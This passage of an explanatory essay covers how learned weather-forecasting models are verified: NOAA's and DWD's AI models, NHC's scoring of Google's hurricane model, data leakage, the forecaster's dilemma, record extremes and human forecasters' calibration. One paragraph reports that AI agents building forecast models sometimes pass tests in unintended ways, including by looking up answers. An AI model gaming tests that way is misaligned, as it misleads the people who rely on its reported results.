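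DWD did give up one safeguard, the bit-for-bit check that ECMWF runs on a new physics-based cycle. Learned models run on hardware that performs many calculations at once, in an order that can vary, so the same input may give very slightly different output. DWD could have forced AICON to give identical results, but decided this wasn't worth the very large amount of computing it would take. Instead it packaged the model with all its software in a container, a sealed bundle that runs the same way on different machines. This makes accidental differences less likely, but engineers can no longer prove a copy correct by showing that its output is identical.

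DWD now bases its official weather warnings partly on AICON's forecasts. It approved AICON knowing it was worse than ICON on some measures, much as ECMWF did with AIFS v2, and kept ICON running.

### The American models

NOAA launched three learned or partly learned models on 17 December 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) produces a single forecast, like the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). AIGEFS produces an ensemble of forecasts, like the physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). HGEFS is a hybrid that combines the two ensembles.

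Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, explain that the developers made AIGFS by fine-tuning an existing Google DeepMind model. The work came out of a NOAA project called EAGLE, which fine-tuned Google's GraphCast on NOAA's own recent analyses. To make an ensemble, the project saved 31 versions of the network during fine-tuning and ran one forecast with each. NOAA planned to compare the results with its other models in real time and on past cases.

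The headline result for AIGFS was a significant reduction in tropical cyclone track errors at longer lead times, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS also uses up to 99.7% less computing power than its physics-based counterpart. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), drawing on NOAA's announcement, reported that the learned ensemble extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over GEFS and that the hybrid consistently beat both ensembles it combines.

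NOAA based these claims on what it called early results and initial testing, so they are weaker evidence than AICON's year of scores. The cyclone claim concerns storms' tracks, not their strength, and AIFS predicts tracks better than strength. If NOAA measured the improvement against GFS, it used a baseline that had a poor 2025 season. In NHC's Atlantic figures, GFS missed a storm's position five days ahead by an average of 362 nautical miles (about 670 km), while the official forecast missed by 169 nautical miles.

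The hybrid's result is easier to believe because it follows from simple statistics. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 10 units and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 7, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 9.5. The learned ensemble in the EAGLE project starts from the same initial conditions as the physics-based one, so their errors must be partly correlated. But the two ensembles compute the rest of the forecast so differently that some of the errors should cancel.

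Combining the learned and physics-based ensembles also makes adoption less drastic. NOAA only had to establish that adding the learned ensemble helped, not that it was good enough to replace the physics-based one.

### A public agency scores Google's hurricane model

NHC issues the official US forecasts for hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the position of the centre at intervals up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its considered reconstruction of where each storm went, and publishes the errors.

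In 2025, NHC used learned models in its real-time work for the first time, including an ensemble from Google DeepMind. News reports that autumn made strong claims for the Google model before NHC had finished its reconstruction of the season. The official results came out on 30 March 2026. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the average of Google's ensemble "slightly outperformed" NHC's own track forecasts in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

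NHC issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic that season, well below the long-term average of about 325. The Google model was not available for the first two storms, so Cangialosi and colleagues left those storms out for every model in the comparison. They included only models that had been available at least two-thirds of the time, so a good model that was often unavailable would be excluded. They scored only guidance that forecasters could have in time. When a model finishes too late, NHC uses its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

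The baseline was CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behavior of past storms. It uses no data on the current state of the atmosphere. Its errors indicate how difficult a season was to forecast. Between 1990 and 2009, they accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's own errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. In the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5's short-range errors were slightly smaller than usual, so the storms were probably a little easier than average to forecast a day or two ahead.

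The table gives the average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for the matched sample.

| Hours ahead | Forecasts | CLIPER5 | NHC official | Google | Google's error compared with NHC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 4% smaller |
| 24 | 170 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 15% smaller |
| 48 | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 16% smaller |
| 72 | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 18% smaller |
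| 96 | 78 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 2% smaller |
| 120 | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 3% larger |

At 72 hours, Google's errors were 18% smaller than NHC's. The lead looks smaller in terms of skill, which is measured against the CLIPER5 baseline, because both forecasts are so much better than that baseline. The model scored 77% and NHC's official forecast 72%. The 18% is more informative for someone deciding which forecast to follow.

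The 0.8-mile lead at 12 hours means very little, because the best track is a smoothed line that, according to Cangialosi and colleagues, can pass 5 to 10 miles from a storm's precise position at a given hour. The leads of 8 miles at 48 hours and 15 miles at 72 hours are harder to attribute to smoothing, which affects both forecasts in the same way and tends to average out over many cases.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts, because the 135 forecasts at 48 hours come from only about 11 storms. One or two storms that suited the Google model could account for much of its lead.

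The eastern Pacific results are a partial check on the Atlantic ones. NHC left out the first five storms there for the same reason, and the Google model again beat the official forecast, from 48 to 120 hours. Its advantage was greatest at 96 hours, when its errors were 27% smaller, whereas in the Atlantic its advantage had almost vanished by then. This difference suggests that one season is too short to show at which range the model is best. But the model beat the official forecast two and three days ahead in both oceans, which seems unlikely to be luck alone.

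Among the individual models in the Atlantic comparison, Google's had the smallest track errors at every range. At five days, only the official forecast and one weighted combination of models did better. The official forecasts aren't an independent benchmark, though, because NHC's forecasters could consult the Google model before issuing them.

NHC has not yet published a comparable assessment of the 2026 season. It scores forecasts only after a season ends, and if it keeps to the same schedule, the results should appear in spring 2027.

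### Who keeps the score

NHC set most of the rules for this comparison long before the Google model existed, and Google did not choose the storms, the baseline, the ranges or the statistics. NHC published results for every model that met its conditions. It could evaluate the Google model without knowing how it worked, because it needed only forecasts delivered on time and a record of where the storms went.

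NHC produces both the official forecast and the best track used to score it against competing forecasts. This conflict of interest is not a serious problem here because satellites and aircraft locate the centre of a strong hurricane quite precisely, and the two-day and three-day errors in the table are many times larger than any doubt about the track. NHC also had a motive to make its own forecasts look good, yet they did worse in the comparison.

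NHC also publishes its own failures. US law requires federal agencies to set performance targets, and NHC's target for 2025 was an average Atlantic track error of 52 nautical miles at 48 hours. It reported narrowly missing this target, with an error of 53.4 nautical miles. Reporting such a small miss makes its evaluations of other organisations' models more credible.

Google can still change its model or stop supplying it, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that many learned models remain under active development. A score for 2025 is therefore evidence about the version that ran that year. For AIGFS, by contrast, NOAA uses its own fine-tuned version of a Google model and can decide when to change it.

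### Past forecasts and live ones

Google's hurricane forecasts had to reach NHC while the storms were still moving, so the developers could not have trained on the outcomes. Many other claims for learned models rest on hindcasts, which are forecasts run for past dates. Hindcasts are easy to run and can cover many years, but they allow the outcomes to leak into the model's training.

Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, propose rules for forecasts that ministries and charities send to small farmers. Learned models have made such forecasts cheap to produce, and buyers often can't tell the good ones from the bad. They argue that if this continues, suppliers will cut quality to save money, and poor forecasts will crowd out useful ones.

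Answers can leak into a model that never trained on the test years if its developers used those years to choose its design. Aitken and colleagues therefore want developers to state which years they used for training, which years they used to choose between versions, and how many versions they tried.

Testing a model against rain gauges left out of its training is also not independent if the gauges cover the same years as the training data, because they measured the same storms. Testing a global model in a new country has a similar problem. If the model was trained on weather from the whole world up to 2022, its training data already included that country's weather up to 2022. According to Aitken and colleagues, only forecasts for later years, or forecasts issued live, provide a fully independent test.

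Researchers sometimes accept a little leakage, or overlap between training and test data, to get more data. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared three Google models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on rainfall forecasts for Africa. The developers had fine-tuned the models on data from 2016 to 2022, but the researchers tested on the years from 2020 onwards and said they preferred the larger sample. The learned models came out ahead by a median of about 5%, doing better in wet regions and worse in dry highlands. For GraphCast, three of the six test years overlap with the fine-tuning, and a 5% advantage is small enough for that to matter. Scoring 2020 to 2022 separately from 2023 to 2025 would help show how much, although ECMWF's upgrade of the physics-based model in June 2023 would complicate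 the comparison.

Hindcasts can also overstate a model's skill even when the model wasn't trained on the test data. Researchers often start them from a reanalysis, a careful reconstruction of past weather made with one fixed system, but a live forecast has to start from whatever analysis is ready in time. In the AIFS episode, a change of analysis alone raised some of the model's errors by up to 20%. Aitken and colleagues ask developers to disclose every such difference between their tests and live use.

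Their rules also cover which forecasts count. They imagine a company whose model predicted the start of each of the last three great floods to within a day. An agency pays for the forecasts and prepares for the next predicted flood, which never comes. The model had predicted ten floods, and the company had reported only the three that happened. Finley, by contrast, published his false alarms. To prevent such selective reporting, a developer should run the model on a regular schedule, as it would run in service, and score every forecast.

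Aitken and colleagues put the burden of proof for private models on the seller. If a company's model predicts rain 30% better than the long-term average, but a free model does so 45% better, the company's claim is true, yet a ministry that pays for its forecasts gets something worse than it could have had for free. A company should therefore have to beat the best open models at the task in question, preferably with those models corrected for local conditions.

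A company that doesn't want to publish the forecasts it sells could deposit them with an independent third party as it issues them. Or it could publish a hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code, which will not match if even one number has changed. Either method proves that the forecast was made before the weather occurred, without revealing it early. Hurricane forecasters get much the same protection because the models' forecasts reach NHC during the storm.

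Aitken and colleagues also require that a human be able to certify that no AI agent used the test data improperly. Developers increasingly use agents to build forecasting models, and these agents sometimes pass tests in ways their users did not intend, including by looking up the answers. The rule includes no method for certifying this, and a researcher who gave an agent free access to the whole archive might find it very hard to do.

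A live record avoids most of these problems but takes time to build. The monsoon, for example, starts only once a year in each place, so a farmer who wants to know whether a new model can predict its arrival would have to wait a decade for ten results.

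## Does the method work for rare, extreme weather?

Meteorologists also have little ground truth for the forecasts that matter most, because extreme weather is rare. A service can check its next-day temperature forecasts every morning, but it may wait years for another storm that kills hundreds of people. Even NHC's comparison of hurricane models for 2025 used about 11 storms at two days ahead, and most hurricanes are not extreme.

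Developers of learned models need the few recorded extremes for both training and testing, but can't use the same storm for both. Bröcker and colleagues urge special care in dividing extremes between the two sets. Developers could add artificial storms to the training data, but the data would then no longer match the statistics of real weather, and experience with language models suggests that training on synthetic data can make a model worse at other things.

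### Scoring only the disasters

Comparing forecasters only on the days when disasters struck rewards those who exaggerate the risk. Suppose that storms strike on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of a storm on each of 16 days, and storms strike on 8 of them. She gives a 0.2% chance on each of the other 984 days, and storms strike on 2. Her rival says 100% every day and would win a comparison limited to the 10 storm days, despite being wrong on the other 990.

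| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,000 days | Brier score, the 10 storm days only |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| Long-term average (1% every day) | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| "Storm" every day | 0.99 | 0 |

The rival forecasts badly over the whole period but perfectly on the storm days. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Newspapers and courts usually examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, which makes honest forecasters look incompetent compared with alarmists. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

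The dilemma also arises with forecasters who exaggerate less crudely. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. The perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part. An "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

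When an outcome is extreme, the unknowable part has probably pushed it in that direction. In this simulation, the perfect forecast averages one third of the outcome. It is too low by 1 when the outcome is 1.5, and too low by 2 when the outcome is 3. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, although nobody could have forecast better. (The effect shrinks when most of the outcome is predictable, so it should distort a two-day forecast less than a ten-day one.)

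### Weighting a score towards the extremes

An evaluator might instead keep every day but give stormy days more weight. Lerch and colleagues explain that this fails for the same reason. If severe outcomes count more, forecasters get their best expected score by inflating the probability of severe outcomes in proportion to the weight, so the score is no longer proper.

The remedy is to weight thresholds instead of days. The continuous ranked probability score, which sums Brier scores over every threshold, has a threshold-weighted version. It gives more weight to extreme thresholds, or counts only those, but it does so on every day, including days when nothing happened:

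twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − **1**(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be *z* or less, and *y* is the actual outcome. **1**(*y* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if the outcome was *z* or less, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator chooses the weight *w*(*z*) before seeing any outcomes. The simplest weight is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a town whose record is 40°C. The forecast is 41°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score for thresholds above 40°C is about 1.4, because the forecast gave too little probability to such heat. If the temperature reaches 38°C, the score is about 0.6, a penalty for the false alarm. A forecaster who ruled out a record would score 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Forecasters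 therefore can't reliably avoid penalties by always predicting a record or by never predicting one.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's weighted score (0.018) was far better than the extremist's (0.575). It was barely better than the score of a forecaster who always gave the long-term distribution (0.019), although the ordinary score had separated these two clearly. In most of their tests, weighted scores also did not make it easier to detect the better of two forecasts. Weighting can stop a bad forecaster from getting the best score, but it cannot make up for having few extreme events to test on.

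### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Researchers can partly get around the shortage of extreme events by withholding one kind from training and then testing the model on it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained an early learned model, FourCastNet, on different selections of weather from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. It also removed a quarter of the data, so a control version left out a random quarter instead and still included strong storms. They trained five networks for each version and tested them on 20 Category 5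 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. The two versions trained on strong storms also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken.

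Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in one day in 2023. Almost all forecasts from the full and control versions took its pressure below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5, while every forecast from the version trained without strong storms kept it above 980. An emergency manager using that version would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and could not have seen the danger in the forecast or in the model's global scores.

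The training data still included many winter storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, so a lack of low-pressure examples does not explain the model's difficulty. Those storms did not help it forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because temperature contrasts drive winter storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. When Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model forecast that basin's Category 5 storms much better than when they removed them from every basin. In the western Pacific, it matched the version trained on all the data on 3 of 13 Category 5 storms. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

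This is good evidence about FourCastNet because the control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to behave the same way, but retraining takes a lot of compute and they tested only one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three newer probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. That is encouraging for users, but it does not settle Sun and colleagues' question, because those models' training data still included the strong storms.

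*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a removal experiment with a better result. Its developers trained a rainfall generator, StormGen, without the 96 most extreme storm periods in its record, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the opening rainfall of each excluded storm, StormGen produced many storms in the excluded range. However, the developers also instructed it to produce a storm of the extreme type. Generating storms larger than those in the training data on request may help someone design a dam, but a forecaster needs to know whether such a storm is coming.

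### Record heat, cold and wind

Learned models can be tested on record-breaking weather without being retrained. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified the records for each month at each point of a global grid from 1979 to 2017, then looked for times in 2018 and 2020 when those records were broken. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for thousands of them.

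Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast (HRES) with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each of which gives a single forecast. Over all cases in 2020, the learned models usually had smaller errors. For record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost every forecast range, especially the shortest. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

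Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They point out that training on squared error makes a model flatten peaks. They add that when cases are chosen by their outcome, even a perfect forecast of the average will underpredict by more as events become more extreme, as in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues.

This objection weakens the argument from growing errors, but it can't explain why HRES did better, because Zhang and colleagues chose HRES's cases by outcome too. In the simulation, a forecaster who drew one plausible outcome at random each time would fall short on extreme days by as much, on average, as the perfect forecaster. Zhang and colleagues also anticipated the dilemma and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record. HRES still did better, and it also offered a better trade-off between missed records and false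 alarms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested four learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using two- to ten-day forecasts over land for 2022. The four included Google's operational model WeatherNext 2 and a small version of its GenCast. They scored every case with the threshold-weighted score, first counting everything beyond the old record and then only what lay far beyond it. They measured distance beyond the record in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in each month's highest (or lowest) value. The table shows the four models' range of improvement over ECMWF's ensemble.

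| Forecast | Beyond the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2 to 10% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% |

The results for wind were mixed. Three of the models beat ECMWF's ensemble at the record boundary, but two of them no longer did so for the most extreme winds ten days ahead, and the small GenCast was worse than the ensemble throughout. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also reports better results from learned ensembles for record heat.

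The heat figures are less impressive than they look. Only 28 cases went two standard deviations beyond the old heat record, and some may belong to the same heatwave, since each grid point and time was counted separately. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so much of the learned models' lead came from raising fewer false alarms. In two-day forecasts of whether heat would pass the old record, fewer false alarms accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain.

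On days when heat records were broken, WeatherNext 2 scored 3% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and 18% worse on the 28 most extreme cases. Those figures don't prove that it is worse at predicting record heat, because scoring only the record days favours an ensemble that predicts records too often. Because of this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, evaluators have a proper score dominated by days without records and an improper score for the days with them. The evidence for cold is stronger. When temperatures fell more than two standard deviations below the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for ECMWF's ensemble (lower is better).

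The results of both studies also depend on which record of past weather the forecasts are scored against. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models trained, contains 5,129 cases of record heat over land in 2022. ECMWF's operational analysis has only 3,514 cases above the same thresholds. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored against the operational analysis, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's at the heat-record boundary, though they mostly regained their lead further out. In the single forecasts for 2020, all three learned models beat HRES on temperature records when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against ECMWF's analysis. HRES was better at predicting the strength of record winds under every reference.

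Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore looks fairly solid for wind and uncertain for temperature. They also checked against ECMWF's analysis, using versions of the learned models adapted to it, and HRES beat those models on temperature too. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid. Neither study can show which analysis is closer to the real atmosphere, and thermometer readings would be a more independent reference.

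A single learned forecast may also contain useful information about extremes even though it flattens their peaks. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected HRES and the three learned models with Gneiting and colleagues' conversion to probabilities before scoring them on extremes. The learned models often scored better than HRES. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of raw forecasts may therefore be too pessimistic for a weather service that corrects its forecasts before issuing them. But the conversion uses hindsight, which probably matters more when there are few test cases.

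The experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues are easier to reconcile. Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data for the tropics. Predicting a record at one place is a milder test, since a global model may have trained on similar weather elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions.

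### Gaps in the observations

For some hazards, meteorologists don't reliably know what happened. Tornadoes are usually too small for weather stations to measure, so evaluators depend on reports, as Finley did. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) built *Extreme Weather Bench*, a public set of test cases from 2020 to 2024, and verified severe storms against reports from the United States, Canada and Australia. Outside the United States they found no comprehensive free archive of high-impact weather, so they compiled a list from international catalogues, research papers and the news. That list could not include storms that nobody reported. Evaluators may therefore score a correct forecast of a tornado over empty country as a false alarm.

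McGovern and colleagues also included marginal cases, in which severe weather was possible but less serious, to penalise models that always predict the worst. But a benchmark made from well-documented disasters is most informative about how models perform in the countries that document them.

Rain forecasts for Africa are also hard to verify, in this case because the network of rain gauges is sparse and shrinking. Nath and colleagues therefore accept no single dataset as the truth. They scored each model separately against three datasets that blend satellite estimates with gauge readings, and treated disagreement between the datasets as a sign of uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate gauge networks, because all three datasets use infrared satellite images and could share their errors. The shortage of gauges also affects training, since ERA5 has known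 biases in African rainfall that a learned model can reproduce.

A global average can hide differences in error between countries. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) breaks down the errors of six learned models in 2020 by country, region and national income. Twelve hours ahead, four of the six did worst in low-income countries. From 48 hours ahead, all six had larger errors in richer countries, and the gap widened the further ahead they forecast.

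Differences in weather probably explain the reversal better than differences in wealth. Many low-income countries lie in the tropics, where temperature and pressure in the upper air change little from day to day, so even a poor forecast has a small error. Masi and Balestriero compared raw errors without giving each country its own baseline, so their figures can't show where the models have the least skill. They also tested models trained on ERA5 against ERA5 itself. Where observations are few, a model that repeats an error in ERA5 would look accurate.

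### How much an average score says about a rare case

Suppose a model has an error of 2°C every day. A new one has an error of 1.9°C on ordinary days but 10°C on one day in a thousand. Its root mean square error, the usual summary measure, is 1.93°C, so it scores better than the old model despite a failure that might lead to deaths. The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a real case of this kind. In forecasts for the United States more than two weeks ahead, learned models beat physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well.

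A model's good average score is strong evidence about how well it will forecast a rare event when the same physical processes produce that event and ordinary weather, and the training data include comparable events, even from another region. The evidence is weak when the training data include nothing comparable, as with Category 5 storms for one version of FourCastNet. A forecaster may not be able to tell from a single forecast which situation applies, because a new local record can resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data, while an unfamiliar weather pattern may not break any record.

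Threshold-weighted scores and removal experiments can narrow the uncertainty, though they need many years of data or repeated training. Aviation has a harder version of this problem because the failure rates it accepts are too low to verify by testing. Physics-based models can also be wrong about extremes, and ECMWF's ensemble often predicted extreme heat that never came. But their equations don't change when weather nears the limits of the historical record, and their errors are at least partly different from those of learned models. Zhang and colleagues want more verification and development before anyone relies solely on learned models for early warnings. That seems reasonable when there are so few extreme cases to learn from.

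## What do human forecasters add, and how did they become well calibrated?

At weather services, people read the models' guidance and decide what official forecast to issue. Forecasters could justify this role by beating the models on average or by knowing on which days a model is going wrong. The first ability doesn't require the second, since someone who averaged four models every morning might beat each of them without ever knowing which to doubt. A hospital that asks a radiologist to catch an AI system's mistakes needs the radiologist to know when to doubt it.

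### How strong will the hurricane get?

NHC scores its forecasters and its models on the same storms, so its scores are good evidence of average performance. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's model predicted storm positions better than the forecasters did up to three days ahead. Forecasters also predict each storm's maximum wind, which was unusually hard that year. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in the official wind speed forecasts were 40 to 50% above their five-year average from 60 hours ahead onwards. The errors of the baseline model, the wind speed counterpart of CLIPER5, rose even more, so the forecasters' skill relative to it stayed near its record.

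The table gives average errors in knots (1.85 km/h each) for the Atlantic in 2025. The consensus is a combination of several models' forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Forecasts | Baseline | NHC official | Google | Consensus (IVCN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 195 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 174 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 48 | 137 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 104 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
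| 96 | 78 | 35.0 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 20.2 |
| 120 | 59 | 37.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.2 |

The forecasters beat the consensus at every range, by 13 to 17% at two to four days ahead, and roughly tied with Google's model. In the eastern Pacific, they beat Google's model at every range but only matched the best consensus methods. Forecasters see most of this guidance before they write their forecasts, so they should at least match it.

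Human forecasters' clearest advantage is in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they made up about 10% of all forecasts. NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Finley's tornado forecasts would have scored 0.23. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's forecasters predicted a larger share of the episodes than any model in the comparison, and had a higher index, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

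This comparison covers storms that did intensify rapidly. If it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did, it is open to the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the extreme events rewards forecasters who predict them too often. But in the eastern Pacific the official forecasts for these storms were still too low on average, so the forecasters were hardly prone to false alarms. A second comparison is fairer because it includes every case in which rapid intensification was either happening or forecast. In that comparison, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific they were among the best up to 36 hours, after which some consensus methods and regional hurricane models did better, though on small samples.

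Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, is the forecasters' best case. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, NHC predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm. It gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and its wind errors up to 96 hours ahead were smaller than those of any of the model guidance. Reinhart is an NHC forecaster, and NHC did less well on other storms that season. It underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before hitting southern Mexico, and it predicted that Jerry would strengthen when it did not.

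NHC's forecasts also change less from one six-hourly issue to the next. In 2023 to 2025, its official Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead were steadier than the main global models and a consensus forecast that was about as accurate. This helps people planning evacuations, but it is a weaker argument for keeping human forecasters, since a program could also move only part of the way towards each new model run. A forecaster who holds back a change she believes in also lacks what Murphy called consistency, because her forecast no longer matches her judgment.

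Error tables also leave out some of what people contribute. When people choose what to observe, the extra data improve every model, so the benefit doesn't appear as a human advantage over the models. In September 2025, Hurricane Humberto and the storm that became Imelda were close enough to affect each other, and model forecasts of Imelda's track differed. NHC tried a new strategy, having a research jet circle both systems on the same flight to collect more observations for the models. Official track forecasts are more accurate when American coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the extra observations, including those from aircraft.

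### When does overruling the model help?

Suppose a model forecasts 20°C and a forecaster changes this to 24°C. She ends up closer to the truth only if the temperature passes 22°C, meaning the model was too low by more than half of her change. If she has no information beyond the model's, and the model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 4°C, her change helps 31% of the time. If a better model halves the standard deviation, the same change helps 16% of the time. As models improve, forecasters therefore need better reasons for a change of the same size, or should make smaller changes.

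By the early 2000s, forecasters' routine edits of temperature forecasts were already hard to justify in the United States. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics* (Baars and Mass, 2005) compared official forecasts at about 30 stations with statistically corrected model output. A simple average of the corrected forecasts matched or beat the forecasters at nearly every station. Forecasters compared best on the first day, when they could use the latest observations, and when temperatures were far from normal. This suggests people add most in unusual weather, as they do with rapid intensification.

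*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) tested more directly how forecasters respond to statistical guidance. In the winter of 1972–73, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave a probability of rain or snow after examining everything except the guidance, then gave a second probability after looking at it.

On average the forecasters moved about a fifth of the way from their own forecast towards the guidance, and their scores hardly changed. The guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle. If the forecasters could tell how far to trust it, they should have moved further in Great Falls, but they moved 18% of the way there and 20% in Seattle.

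Forecasters in the experiment read the guidance last, after taking in most of the same information, so a small shift was partly reasonable. But under squared error, a forecast halfway between two others never scores worse than the average of their two scores. The Great Falls forecasters could have gained something by moving halfway to the guidance every time, without knowing which days to do it on.

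NHC's annual reports average over all cases, so they don't show whether its forecasters know when to overrule Google's model. When the forecasters and the model differed by more than, say, 50 nautical miles, NHC could count how often each was closer. Choosing cases by the size of the disagreement, which is known in advance, would avoid the forecaster's dilemma. During the months of daily use that Göcke and colleagues describe, German forecasters could see AICON's mistakes within a day or two of reading its output, which might be how they learn when to doubt it.

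### Learning to state a probability

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. According to Murphy and Winkler, meteorology was apparently still the only field that regularly issued probabilities to the public in 1973. By then, the Service's forecasters had several years of daily practice at a task that few other experts had tried.

Four forecasters in Denver took part in a temperature forecasting experiment from August 1972 to March 1973. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that they averaged 26 years of forecasting experience and almost six years of experience forecasting with probabilities. Two of them gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider one with a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the narrower range 45%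 of the time and inside the wider one 73% of the time. Both differences from the stated chances are small enough that they could be due to luck.

The other two forecasters instead took ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F (about 3°C and 5°C), and stated the chance that the temperature would fall inside. Over 122 forecasts, they gave the narrower range an average chance of 60%, but the temperature fell inside it 46% of the time. For the wider range, the figures were 80% and 66%. The two pairs may simply have differed in ability, since each had only two people. Still, these experienced forecasters were clearly overconfident about the next day's temperature in their own city when they had to state their forecasts in an unfamiliar way.

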